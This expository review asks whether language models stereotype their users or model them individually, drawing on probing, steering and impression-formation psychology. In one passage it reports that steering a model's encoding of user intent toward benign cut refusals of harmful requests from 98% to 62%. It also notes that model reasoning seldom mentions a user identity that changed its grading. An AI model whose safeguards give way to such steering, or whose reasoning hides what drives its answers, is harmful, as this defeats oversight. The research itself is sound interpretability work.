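# Stereotype lookup versus individualized modeling of the user in language models

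## What a language model encodes about its user, and the two ways to read it

Large language models adapt their answers to the user, often when the user has disclosed nothing about themselves. Age, gender, education and nationality leave traces in spelling, vocabulary and choice of topic. A model's *user model* is whatever it encodes about the user that can affect its answers. A user model can be wrong. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) describes a simulated user who introduces himself as a man and then talks about clothing design, a hobby stereotypically associated with women. Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google, ends up treating him as a woman.

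There are two ways to read what happened to him. A stereotype is a generalization about a group applied to one of its members, whether accurate or not. On the *stereotype lookup* reading, the model assigns the user to a group and uses what is typical of that group. It took clothing design as a sign that he was a woman and gave him what it would give a woman. On the *individualized modeling* reading, the model tracks this person's own stated beliefs, goals and knowledge, and revises its estimate as evidence arrives. His case would then be an error in a process that is usually accurate. One mistake is compatible with either reading, so choosing between them requires measuring the user model itself.

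### Measuring a user model

According to Neplenbroek and colleagues, older dialogue systems stored facts about the user as text or vectors in an external memory. A language model has no such memory. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines the user model as the set of inferences a model makes about the user during their interaction, and notes that these inferences are hard to access because they have no fixed position in the text.

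Researchers can examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Each layer produces a list of these numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). In the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, each list has 5,120 numbers. Any information about the user that influences the next word must be encoded in these activations.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read an attribute from those numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives its form as

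$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $W$ and $b$ are weights learned from labelled examples, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. Neplenbroek and colleagues append the words "I think the race of this user is" to a conversation, take the activations at that point, and let the probe choose between four racial groups and a "no information" option.

How well a probe reads the model's view of the user depends heavily on the probe's training examples. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on prompts that contained an explicit cue to the user's attributes. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but 0.43 on natural conversations. The target in the natural conversations was the model's own multiple-choice answer about the user because, they argue, a probe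 should recover who the model takes the user to be, even when the model is wrong.

Surprisal does without a trained classifier. It is the negative log probability the model gives to a word,

$$s(w) = -\log p(w \mid \text{context}),$$

so a low value means the model expected that word. After "I think the gender of this user is", one compares the surprisal of "female", "male" and "non-binary" and takes the lowest. A rare word may start at a disadvantage that has nothing to do with the user, which is one reason to compare conversations with and without the cue of interest.

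Steering changes the activations instead of reading them. Researchers find a direction $v$ that separates, say, male from female users, add it with some strength $N$ while the model is writing,

$$h' = h + Nv,$$

and see whether the answer changes. It is a blunt tool. When Neplenbroek and colleagues raised $N$, the user's group took up more and more of the answer, until the answer was ill-formed and consisted only of the group's name. Holmov and colleagues flipped 78% of Llama's predictions about the attribute they were steering, but also 37%, on average, of its predictions about the twelve attributes they were trying to leave alone.

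Finally, one can ask the model, either directly ("What is my race?") or indirectly, by requesting something for which race might matter, such as a story about the user at a festival of their own culture. Direct questions work poorly for anything the user has not stated. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) asked three models to infer the race of users whose prompts contained cues that they were Black. When the prompt stated the identity, Llama 3.1 and GPT-5.2 named it over 99% of the time, and OLMo 2 named it 65.1% of the time. When the only cue was dialect, the rate fell to 14.5% for Llama and 9.7% for GPT-5.2. When the cues were in the preceding conversation, the rate was below 2% for all three models.

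The models had still encoded information about the user. In conversations that touched on stereotypically Asian topics but never mentioned race, Neplenbroek and colleagues' probe classified Gemma's user as Asian 98.8% of the time, against 7.4% in neutral conversations. When asked directly, no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of cases, for any group. Llama's festival story included Korean street food and K-pop.

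A model's written reasoning can also omit information about the user that affects its answers. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues told recent Claude models who their user was. The names of well-known AI researchers shifted the models' stated confidence and their grading of other answers, but the reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 0.84% of trials. One alternative is to train a second network to answer questions from the model's activations. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) reports that such a decoder accurately reveals user attributes, along with other information that models fail to report about themselves.

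### The dashboard study of 2024

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) brought much of this toolkit to the study of chatbots in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 role-play users of an assigned age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, and trained probes on Llama 2's activations for the resulting conversations. The best probes recovered the assigned attribute with 94 to 98% accuracy. A second set, trained on the end of the user's own message, was slightly less accurate but worked better for steering the chatbot's answers. On 30 questions per attribute, GPT-4 matched pairs of steered answers to the correct groups at least 93% of the time. Steering also had some unwelcome effects. When asked about transport to Hawaii, the chatbot originally offered direct and connecting flights, but when steered toward a user of low socioeconomic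 status, it said there were no direct flights.

The team then showed the readings in a dashboard beside the chat window and let 19 people use it. After six turns, the dashboard matched participants' own account of their age, gender and education 78% of the time on average. Across all turns, it was more accurate for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed him as female. The probe had correctly read the model's mistaken representation of his gender.

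Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they worked with one model and synthetic conversations. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that wording alone, with no language model involved, predicts the user attributes in their data almost as well as their probes do. Their probes, like those in most later probe studies, can also only return a group, such as "male" or "female". If a model also encoded that a particular man sews for his daughter's theatre club, the probe would miss it, so the absence of such details from the probe's output is not evidence for stereotype lookup.

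### Decodable and used

If a probe can read an attribute from a model's activations, the information is present there, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. The probe's weights come from the researcher, so the model may have no component that reads the activations in the same way.

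*Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a model uses a piece of information by removing it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Belinkov's review, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), reports that when grammatical properties were removed in this way, high probe accuracy did not necessarily go with a large drop in performance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes easily read the count from the parts of the activations that correspond to the objects, but swapping those parts for others did not affect the prediction. In the middle layers, a swap changed the prediction even though probes found little there.

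For user models, Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, put the requirement formally. Implicit personalization means adapting answers to attributes of the user that the model inferred and was not told. Their example is the color of a football, where American spelling calls for "brown" and British spelling for black and white. If $B$ is the inferred background and $Y$ the answer, personalization takes place when there are two backgrounds $b_0$ and $b_1$ such that

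$$P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(B=b_0)) \neq P(Y \mid \mathrm{do}(B=b_1)),$$

where "do" means that someone sets the background by intervention and does not merely observe it. In 2024 they judged that nobody could locate $B$ inside a model well enough to set it, so they rewrote prompts to suggest a different background while keeping the meaning fixed.

Later work intervenes inside the model and provides fairly convincing evidence that models use some of the user information they encode. When Holmov and colleagues shifted Llama's encoding of the user's intent from adversarial toward benign, without changing the harmful request, refusals fell from 98% to 62%. Shifting the encoding of the user's gender had no more effect than a random shift of the same size. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared matched conversations with and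 without demographic cues. The size of the difference in activations correlated with how much a model's film recommendations changed, at up to 0.87, but the correlation was weak where the recommendations hardly changed. In one set of conversations with Qwen3-8B, suppressing the direction associated with race lowered the share of race-associated films by about 13 percentage points, while suppressing a random direction had almost no effect, though this reduction required a push well beyond exact removal.

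Yan and colleagues describe a chain from cue to activation to recommendation, but they don't claim that the model first infers an identity. Someone who mentions Kwanzaa may get related films because Kwanzaa is now a topic of the conversation. In that case the model uses the cue, but not necessarily as information *about the user*.

### The user, the third person and the simulated person

A person can appear in a model's input in three roles. They can be the user, as in every case above except the vision models. They can also be someone the model judges, such as a job applicant or a patient whose record it reads, or someone it is told to simulate, such as a retired teacher whose survey answers it should predict. Experiments on all three roles are used in arguments about stereotyping, and it is easy to conflate their results.

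The same output means different things in different roles. If a researcher supplies only an age, a gender and a level of education and asks for that person's opinions, a group-typical answer is close to the best anyone could give. When a model gives a user the group-typical answer unasked, it is guessing about someone who is present and could have corrected it. The evidence also differs, because a record or profile often states the group outright, while a user mostly reveals it in passing. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that when models represent a patient's race, explicit labels and indirect cues, such as the patient's language or country, involve only partly overlapping neurons. If the form of the cue matters that much within one role, transfer between roles has to be tested separately.

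A conversation can also involve two roles, when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) assigns the model a character and the user is quite different from that character. *System prompts vs partner adaptation in LLMs* finds that following the instructions and adapting to the user may compete. A model that plays its character faithfully might therefore seem insensitive to its user for reasons unrelated to how it models the user. The same mechanisms could still represent both characters and users. A model that tracks a story character's false beliefs may well track its user's too, but doing so in a story doesn't establish that it does so for the user.

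### What the two readings predict

Stereotype lookup and individualized modeling can predict the same answer for a user who fits the stereotype, so typical users do little to distinguish the two readings. Their predictions differ in the following situations.

| Situation | Stereotype lookup predicts | Individualized modeling predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The user contradicts the stereotype | The estimate follows the group that the topic suggests, even against what the user has said | What the user has said prevails; the man who designs clothes remains a man |
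| Evidence accumulates | The estimate settles on a group, and further details matter only if they point to another group | The estimate grows more specific to the person and reverses when new facts warrant it |
| Attributes are combined | Each group contributes its typical profile, or one group crowds out the other | The combination can have features that neither group suggests, and two people with the same attributes can get different estimates |
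| Several models are compared | Models share the same errors about atypical users, because they learned the same generalizations | Models converge on what the user has revealed, including where it is atypical of the group |
| The user holds a false belief | The model assumes what the group typically believes, or assumes the user knows the facts | The model keeps this user's mistaken belief apart from the facts and answers with it in view |

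The rows differ in how well they distinguish the two readings. Agreement between models is weak evidence because both readings predict some of it, and only the pattern of errors distinguishes them. Cases that contradict a stereotype are a better test, and Neplenbroek and colleagues built a set of conversations for this. False beliefs are a better test still if the experimenter asks about the belief itself. In one case from Jin and colleagues, the inferred background is whether the user believes misinformation, but "believer in misinformation" is another group. Individualized modeling requires the model to identify which claim this user accepts and to stop attributing it to them once they change their mind.

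Both columns describe pure cases. A model could also start from a *group prior*, an estimate based only on group membership, and move away from it as it receives individuating information. This information consists of facts about the particular person, such as what they said, did or answered. The model would behave like the left-hand column early in a conversation and like the right-hand column later, so a test should measure how far a given fact moves the estimate.

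## How psychologists distinguish category-based from individuating impressions

An impression of a stranger is *category-based* if the perceiver (the person forming it) relies on beliefs about the stranger's group, and *individuating* if the perceiver builds it from the stranger's own attributes. Between 1986 and 1990, long before anyone asked about this distinction in language models, psychologists proposed several theories that people form both kinds of impression, and tried to specify when they form each.

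### Brewer's dual-process model

Marilynn Brewer coined the term "dual-process model" in 1988 for her account of how people form impressions. *Dual-Process Models* (Moskowitz, 2005) explains that the process begins with *identification*. The perceiver notices someone and sorts them by a few well-practised categories, such as age, sex and race, without conscious effort. The process stops there if the person has no bearing on the perceiver's goals, which is why most people never form an impression of a clerk stacking shelves.

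If the person does matter, the perceiver usually goes on to *typing*. They compare the person with stored types, starting with a broad one and moving to narrower ones if the fit is poor. Brewer's example goes from older men to businessmen to the tight-fisted boss who is a stickler for detail. Each narrower type is a subtype of the one before, so the first category constrains all the later ones. For example, a perceiver who first sees someone as a teenager and then learns that he writes for *Rolling Stone* will see him as a "whiz kid", which is a kind of teenager. A perceiver who hears about the same writer without learning his age will see him simply as a writer.

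The alternative to typing is *personalization*, in which the perceiver organizes information around the individual. Brewer illustrates this with the sentence "Janet is a nurse". A perceiver who types Janet classifies her as a nurse and assumes that whatever is typical of nurses is true of her. If the perceiver personalizes her instead, being a nurse becomes one of Janet's attributes, and it includes only those aspects of nursing that are true of her.

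Brewer also describes *individuation*, in which the perceiver treats someone as a special case within a category. It is easy to mistake for personalization because both produce detailed impressions, but a detailed impression can still be category-based. For example, viewers probably had a very specific impression of the first anchorwoman on American national television news, but it was an impression of an unusual newscaster.

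In Brewer's model, the perceiver's goals determine whether an impression is category-based or personalized. Personalization requires some emotional investment, which arises either because the other person is tied to the perceiver's identity or because the perceiver needs something from them.

### The continuum model

Fiske and Neuberg (1990), in *A Continuum of Impression Formation, from Category-Based to Individuating Processes*, replaced the two routes with a single scale of how much the perceiver uses the other person's particular attributes. The perceiver moves through up to four stages.

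1. *Initial categorization.* The perceiver assigns the person to a category at once. The category tends to be one that is physically visible, comes up first, stands out in the setting or is already on the perceiver's mind. Here it is "librarian".
2. *Confirmation.* If the person is of any interest, the perceiver looks at their other attributes and checks them against the category. A quiet, orderly librarian fits, and the impression stays category-based.
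3. *Recategorization.* If the attributes don't fit, the perceiver looks for a category that accommodates them. A loud librarian with a motorcycle might become "a rebel librarian" or remind the perceiver of a particular friend.
4. *Attribute-by-attribute integration.* If no category will do, the perceiver considers the attributes one at a time and combines them. "Librarian" is still in the mix, but as one attribute among several.

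A perceiver's position on the scale depends on how well the information fits the category, how much attention the perceiver pays to that information, and how motivated they are to be accurate. *Category-based and attribute-based reactions to others* (Fiske, Neuberg and colleagues, 1987) tested the role of fit. In the first experiment, participants rated the likability of occupations and traits separately, then in a later session evaluated people described by an occupation and several traits together. The researchers correlated these evaluations with the earlier ratings. Evaluations depended relatively more on the occupation when the combination was easy to categorize, and relatively more on the traits when it was hard to categorize. In the second experiment, participants thought aloud. They checked the fit between occupation and traits without being asked to, and some invented subcategories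 or compared the person with themselves, which corresponds to the third stage.

Moskowitz illustrates the role of motivation with a 1987 experiment by Neuberg and Fiske. Participants expected to work with a partner who was leaving hospital. Some heard that the partner had schizophrenia, a label that carries negative expectations, and others heard no label. Some could win a cash prize that depended on the pair's joint performance. Among participants whose partner had the label, those with a prize at stake took twice as long to form an impression as those without one. Reading time is only a proxy for effort, though, and Moskowitz points out that people can work quite hard to keep a stereotype intact.

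Motivation also affects how much the order of information influences an impression. In a study by Kruglanski and Freund, participants who evaluated a job candidate under time pressure gave more weight to what they read first. Tetlock found that order did not affect the impressions of participants who knew in advance that they would have to justify them.

### Stereotype and behaviour in one network

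In Brewer's model, as in Fiske and Neuberg's, perceivers start with the category and consider the person's attributes later, if at all. Kunda and Thagard proposed in 1996 that perceivers use both at once. According to Freeman and Chwe, Kunda and Thagard's theory assumes that stereotypes and individuating information do not differ in any basic way and that only the strength of the information matters.

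In *Making Sense of People*, Thagard and Kunda (1997) describe the theory as *parallel constraint satisfaction*. Each concept that might apply to a person is a unit in a network, with positive links between concepts that go together and negative links between concepts that conflict. Observed facts receive strong activation, which spreads to the other units. All units update together repeatedly until their activations stop changing. Units that end above a threshold, such as 0, count as part of the impression, and a unit's final activation can also express how strongly the perceiver accepts the concept.

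Their example comes from an experiment by Sagar and Schofield from 1980. When a Black person pushed someone, observers took it for a violent push, and when a White person did exactly the same, they took it for a jovial shove. A small version of the network has three inferred units: *aggressive* ($a$), *violent push* ($v$) and *jovial shove* ($j$). With illustrative weights and a simpler update rule than the original program's, the values are

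$$a = 0.6g + 0.25v - 0.25j$$
$$v = 0.75 + 0.25a - 0.5j$$
$$j = 0.75 + 0.45c - 0.25a - 0.5v$$

The 0.75 is the support the observed push gives to either interpretation. This observer associates Black people with aggression, so the group term $g$ is 1 if the observer sees that the person is Black and 0 otherwise. The context term $c$ is 1 if the two people were laughing together and 0 otherwise.

When the pusher is Black, there is no laughter, and the three inferred units start at zero, the first cycle brings *aggressive* to 0.6 and both interpretations of the push to 0.75. In the second cycle, *aggressive* stays at 0.6 and starts to favour one interpretation, which falls to 0.525 while the other falls to 0.225. After more cycles, *aggressive* settles at 0.8 and the two interpretations at 0.9 and 0.1. Readers can check these final values by putting them back into the equations.

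| What the observer sees | Aggressive | Violent push | Jovial shove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A White person pushes someone | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A Black person pushes someone | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| A Black person pushes someone, and both are laughing | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.85 |

(In Thagard and Kunda's own figure, the White person's network settles on the jovial shove. It ties here because the small version contains nothing else to tip it.)

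In the second row, the stereotype changes the meaning of the push. In the third, the laughter changes the meaning back and lowers the person's estimated aggressiveness from 0.80 to 0.50, although laughter has no direct link to aggressiveness. But the stereotype still has an effect, since *aggressive* would be below zero for a White person in the same scene. No stage is purely category-based or purely individuating.

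The theory also covers people who belong to two stereotyped groups at once, a case that is hard to explain with models in which one category dominates at a time. Thagard and Kunda acknowledge that the theory covers only the relatively automatic part of forming an impression. For example, the network doesn't model a perceiver who discounts a stranger's friendliness after reflecting that the stranger is at a job interview.

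### How much one fact about a person counts

Information is *diagnostic* to the extent that it is relevant to the judgment being made. A student's grades are diagnostic of academic ability, but their favourite colour is not. The same fact can be highly diagnostic for one judgment and useless for another.

In 1980 Locksley, Borgida, Brekke and Hepburn reported that a single diagnostic behaviour could outweigh gender. Participants who knew only someone's gender expected men to be more assertive than women. Those who also read about one occasion when the person behaved assertively judged men and women about equally assertive. The result surprised psychologists, who had come to regard stereotypes as hard to dislodge.

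Kunda, Sinclair and Griffin later showed that a stereotype can seem to have no effect on trait ratings but still affect predictions about behavior. In their study, as Thagard and Kunda describe it, participants judged a construction worker and an accountant, neither of whom had reacted to an insult. Participants rated the two men as equally unaggressive, consistent with the 1980 result, but still thought the construction worker more likely to punch someone or curse. Thagard and Kunda explain this with the links in the network. Ignoring an insult counts against *aggressive* but does not affect *working class*, which has its own link to punching and cursing.

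On average, individuating information affects impressions much more than group membership does. In *How and When Do Individuating Information and Social Category Information Influence Implicit Judgments*, Rubinstein and Jussim (2025) cite a 1996 meta-analysis of explicit judgments (those that people report directly). Highly diagnostic information had an average effect of $r = .71$ when participants also knew the person's group. Group membership had an average effect of $r = .25$ even when participants knew nothing else. Squaring these correlations shows that the information explained about 50% of the variance in judgments and group membership about 6%. The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of individuating information, because the experimenters chose how revealing to make it, whereas much of what people learn about strangers in everyday life is ambiguous.

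Rubinstein and Jussim's main concern is with implicit judgments, which researchers measure indirectly. Most of the studies use the Implicit Association Test, in which participants sort words or pictures as fast as they can. The pairings sometimes agree with a stereotype and sometimes contradict it, and the score is

$$D = \frac{\text{mean time, contradicting pairings} - \text{mean time, agreeing pairings}}{\text{standard deviation of the participant's times}}$$

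A score above zero means the participant responded faster when the pairings matched the stereotype. In the versions relevant here, the pictures or names belong to two specific people, such as a Black and a White college applicant.

Across 14 studies, the average bias in participants' response times was 0.71 standard deviations when they knew only the two people's groups. (This is a different scale from the correlation of .71 above.) The bias fell to 0.08, still very slightly in the direction of the stereotype, when participants had also read information that contradicted the stereotype. That information should have reversed the bias, as it did in explicit judgments. All 25 effects on explicit measures went against the stereotype, with sizes from 0.63 to 2.39, meaning that participants said the person who defied the stereotype had more of the trait in question.

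Diagnosticity accounts for part of the variation. In a 2018 experiment by Rubinstein, Jussim and Stevens, participants saw a full application, a partial one or none for Black and White college applicants. The implicit association of the White applicant with intelligence was weaker when the application was more diagnostic. The researchers concluded that full applications brought this bias into line with the facts, but they had counted scores up to 0.15 as no bias. When Rubinstein and Jussim compared the scores with zero, some bias remained. A later set of studies found no effect of diagnosticity on implicit judgments, so it is uncertain whether implicit bias weakens as diagnosticity increases.

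Liking is harder to change than beliefs about traits. McConnell and colleagues had participants read about a person's good or bad behaviour. Implicit attitudes toward people from non-stigmatized groups followed the behaviour and reversed when it did. Implicit attitudes toward Black people, heavier people and people the researchers classed as unattractive stayed negative whatever the participants read. Navon and colleagues tested attitudes toward celebrities, because people already know a good deal about them. Participants said they preferred certain Black celebrities to certain White ones. They showed no implicit preference when the test used only names, but favoured the White celebrities when it used photographs. Participants knew the same things about the celebrities in both cases, and only the visibility of the group differed.

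Rubinstein and Jussim are cautious about concluding that people individuate in what they say but stereotype underneath. Response times are noisy and may be harder to change than ratings, while explicit ratings may be inflated because participants can see which answer the experimenter expects. Rubinstein and Jussim think the gap between the two measures is too large and consistent for such artefacts to explain most of it, but they don't claim to have ruled them out. Nearly all the information also came in short written descriptions, and participants were tested straight afterwards, so the studies provide little evidence about whether the effect lasts.

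### Activating a stereotype and applying it

Kunda and Spencer (2003) call a stereotype *activated* when it becomes accessible in a perceiver's mind, and *applied* when the perceiver uses it to judge someone. Activation makes application possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the perceiver may have better information or may notice the stereotype and correct for it.

According to Moskowitz, perceivers can correct a biased judgment only if they are aware of the bias, want to remove it, have some idea of which way it pushes the judgment, and have the mental resources to adjust. If their idea of the bias is wrong, they can adjust too little or too much. A fair judgment may come from someone for whom the stereotype never came to mind, someone who had it in mind but found the facts more persuasive, or someone who deliberately overrode it. These three perceivers might give identical answers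 in a relaxed setting but would behave differently under time pressure.

The construction worker example shows the opposite problem, because the stereotype had no visible effect on the trait ratings but participants applied it when the question changed. Researchers who want to show that a stereotype isn't in use have to test more than one kind of judgment.

### What carries over to language models

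Stereotype lookup resembles Brewer's typing, and individualized modeling resembles her personalization. Her anchorwoman example is a warning for anyone who studies user models, since a model could encode a lot of detail about a user and still organize it around the group. One could test for this with the man who designs clothes by asking the model about things he never mentioned. If the model fills these gaps with whatever is typical of women, or of men who like fashion, that would suggest it has organized the detail around a category. This is weak evidence at best, because using the group average can also be sensible when the model has no better information.

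Motivation has no clear counterpart in language models. People fall back on categories because attention takes effort and most strangers don't matter to them. A standard language model spends roughly the same computation on every token, whoever wrote it. (The "attention" in its architecture is a way of combining information from different tokens and has little in common with human attention.) One could tell a model that its score depends on understanding its partner, as Neuberg and Fiske told their participants, but any change would show only how the model responds to that sentence. Letting it reason for longer before it answers is probably a closer match to human effort. Longer reasoning might also allow something like correction, although it wouldn't give the model a motive to correct itself.

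The informational conditions carry over much better, because an experimenter can set them in text. The experimenter can vary how well a user's details fit their apparent group, how diagnostic the details are, whether the group comes first or last, and how often the conversation mentions the group. Fiske and colleagues' first experiment needs hardly any adaptation. The experimenter would collect the model's ratings of occupations and traits separately, then its ratings of people who combine them, and test which of the separate ratings predict the combined ones. Kunda, Sinclair and Griffin's design would also work, with one question about a trait and another about behaviour.

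The distinction between activating a stereotype and applying it corresponds fairly closely to the distinction between information that a probe can decode and information that a model uses. (Stereotype activation is not the same as a network's activations.) The gap between implicit and explicit measures is a looser parallel. Probe results also differ from a model's answers to direct questions about the user, but a probe doesn't measure response times, and a model's polite answer to a question about race may reflect training on how to answer such questions. Psychologists have the same worry about participants who want to appear unbiased.

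Most of these experiments also concern someone the participant reads about but never meets, so their results may not apply to how a model forms impressions of its user. Neuberg and Fiske's study is the closest to the model's situation, because its participants expected to work with their partner.

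## The case that models look up a stereotype

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, and in that text some words appear more often near mentions of some groups of people. "Nurse" appears near "she" more often than "plumber" does, and a model that learns such regularities predicts better. According to the stereotype lookup reading, the same regularities produce the user model. On this reading, a cue that co-occurred with a group in the training text, such as a name, a job or a hobby, moves the model's activations along the direction that encodes that group, and the answer shifts toward whatever is typical of the group.

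In its pure form, the position amounts to an equation for the probability of an answer $y$ given a cue $c$:

$$P(y \mid c) = \sum_g P(g \mid c)\,P(y \mid g)$$

where $g$ ranges over the groups the user might belong to. No model has to carry out this sum explicitly. What matters is that the last factor doesn't contain $c$, so the cue affects the answer only by changing the odds of each group. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model would suggest nursing over engineering to 60% of women and 30% of men, and that it gives a user who mentions softball an 80% chance of being a woman. It will suggest nursing with probability $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.54$. If a mention of ballet also implies an 80% chance, that user will hear about nursing exactly as often, although ballet and softball have little in common.

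### Names, jobs and tastes

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, looked for each link of this chain. They studied four open-weight models: Magistral 24B from France, Qwen3 14B from China, and GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo 2 1B from the United States. They wrote 2,500 messages in which users stated their gender, their race (Black or White) and whether they were rich or poor, and trained linear probes on the models' activations. Each message also mentioned someone with different attributes, such as a rich neighbour, so that the probes would learn to identify the user's attributes rather than anyone else's. They then applied the same probes to messages that contained only a name, a job or a preference.

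The readings followed the group statistics closely. For Magistral, the gender probe ranked a typical female first name above a typical male one about 99% of the time. In the three larger models, the gender reading for jobs had a rank correlation of 0.79 to 0.87 with the share of women in each occupation. The class reading had a lower correlation with hourly wages, at 0.40 to 0.70. The team also compared the readings with a survey in which 398 Americans placed 59 items, including sports, foods and vehicles, on scales of gender, race and class. Among pairs of items that the respondents clearly distinguished, GPT-OSS ordered 80% as the respondents did for gender and race, and 68% for class. Chance would be 50%, and the model did no better than that when ordering clothing by class.

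OLMo's developers publish its training text, so Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could check the first link as well. They sampled passages that mention a job or a sport and had GPT-5 label the gender of the person doing it. The share of women in the passages correlated with OLMo's gender reading at 0.80 for jobs and 0.78 for sports. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Showing that the text causes the association would require changing the text and retraining the model.

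For the last link, the team put a sport into the system prompt as a stored "memory" about the user and asked the model to choose between a stereotypically male and a stereotypically female occupation. They report that GPT-5 chose the male-stereotyped occupation in 82.7% of cases when the sport was associated with men and 62.5% when it was associated with women. (The label on their chart could also mean that 62.5% of the choices for sports associated with women were *female*-stereotyped, which would make the gap wider.) When users asked for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman", GPT-5 declined over 98% of the time. A developer who tested only the explicit question would conclude that gender didn't influence the model's career advice.

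This last result is weaker support for lookup than it first appears. GPT-5's weights are closed, so nobody outside OpenAI can probe how a sport changes its activations. The sport could also lead directly to the career advice, as with Kwanzaa and the film recommendations, since a powerlifter's strength might make them seem suited to construction work. Steering showed that the open models use the group directions for some purposes, because adding the race direction changed their guesses about whether a user's parents came from France or Nigeria. But answering that question practically requires a stereotype, and the steering tests didn't cover career advice.

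### Changing one feature of a message

An informal blog post from August 2026 tests smaller cues. Its author worked mainly with the small 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and used probes modelled on those of Chen and colleagues. The author edited 48 neutral messages about everyday topics to make 520 pairs that differed in a single feature, then measured how far each edit moved the probes. Adding one emoji changed the gender reading in 15% of the relevant messages, always from male to female. More complex grammar tended to raise the education reading, by around 17% with one edit. A budget or luxury word changed the reading of socioeconomic status in 27% of the pairs that tested it. Expanding contractions or switching between American and British spelling had almost no effect.

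The gender probe had a strong male default and gave a neutral question a 0.94 probability of coming from a man. "As a dad of three" raised this to 0.996, while "as a mum of three" only lowered it to about 0.5. In log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, the two phrases moved the reading by the same amount in opposite directions, from about 2.75 for the neutral question to 5.5 for the dad and 0 for the mum, but the shift for the mum was only enough to cancel the male default. This looks like a crude form of lookup, because the word "mum" should be enough to identify the user as a woman.

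However, the probe may be responding partly to male words, whoever they refer to. It scored "My husband and I" as more male (0.97) than the neutral question, although most people who write that phrase are women. The author reports a separate check that suggested the gender probe does follow the user. These results come from single phrases in one small model, and they may reflect the probe more than the model's estimate of its user.

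### What the wording gives away on its own

A probe can score well without revealing anything about a user model if the answer is already obvious from the text. *How High Is 0.6?*, a single-author paper from October 2026, measures how serious this problem is for the dashboard study. The author trained classifiers on counts of words, word pairs and short character sequences in Chen and colleagues' released conversations. The table compares their accuracy with that of the published probes.

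| Attribute | Published probe | Wording of the whole conversation | Wording of the user's turns only | Wording, trained on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama 2's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The classifier could identify the attribute from the user's turns alone, so it didn't depend on hints in the chatbot's replies. The drop in the last column suggests that some of the cues it used were specific to the model that wrote the conversations. A classifier that learns how GPT-3.5 portrays teenagers does worse on teenagers portrayed by Llama 2.

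These results make the 2024 accuracies much weaker evidence that Llama 2 has any kind of user model, but they don't show that it lacks one. Chen and colleagues had the conversations written to reflect each attribute, so the text was bound to reveal it, and a model that did represent its user would have produced the same scores. *How High Is 0.6?* reaches the same conclusion and adds that a proper test would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

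Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's design avoids part of the problem. A word counter that had learned from "I'm a woman" would have almost no basis for inferring a user's gender from their work as a nanny. Their probes could make that inference only because the model had already associated nannies with women. This is good evidence for an association inside the model, which the first half of the lookup argument requires.

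In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) asked three small models to write messages from users with particular traits, such as "friendly and meticulous", and trained probes to recover whether the imagined user was warm or cold, and competent or incompetent. The probes beat a word-count classifier, used as a baseline for wording, at most layers. On 2,000 real opening messages, a lower competence reading from the probes predicted more hedging in the reply. In Llama 3.1 8B, the paper's regression implies that a user at the top of the competence scale would get less than a third as many hedging words as one at the bottom.

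The team's probes gave lower competence readings for texts in African American Language than for matched versions in the English typical of White Americans, as one would expect if dialect activated a racial stereotype. But the "incompetent" messages the probes had learned from were full of informal spellings such as "gonna", which also occur in African American Language online, so the probes could be giving lower readings to informal writing by anyone. The team's word-count baseline was also easier to beat than the one in *How High Is 0.6?*, because it ignored the short character sequences that capture spelling and style.

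### Whether the answer depends on the group

Lookup also requires the answer to depend on the user's group and not on the cue that signals it. Different cues for one group should then change answers in similar ways, while the same kind of cue for two groups should change them in different ways. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* measured how far each cue moved each answer from its no-cue baseline across 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. The shifts correlated at about 0.66 between different kinds of cue for the same racial group, but at about 0.98 between Black and White users given the same kind of cue, so the kind of cue mattered more than the group.

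The researchers chose questions whose correct answers don't depend on race, so the models may have had little that was typical of either group to look up. Film recommendations leave more room for stereotypes, and Yan and colleagues found significant shifts in them for cues associated with Black users and with children in all five models they tested. Even so, much of the change in activations was specific to each conversation. When they reconstructed the activation change for a conversation with two kinds of cue from single-cue versions of the same conversation, the fit averaged 0.65 out of 1. It fell to about 0.10 when they used single-cue versions of a different conversation about the same groups. If every cue had activated a single group direction, those versions would have been much more interchangeable.

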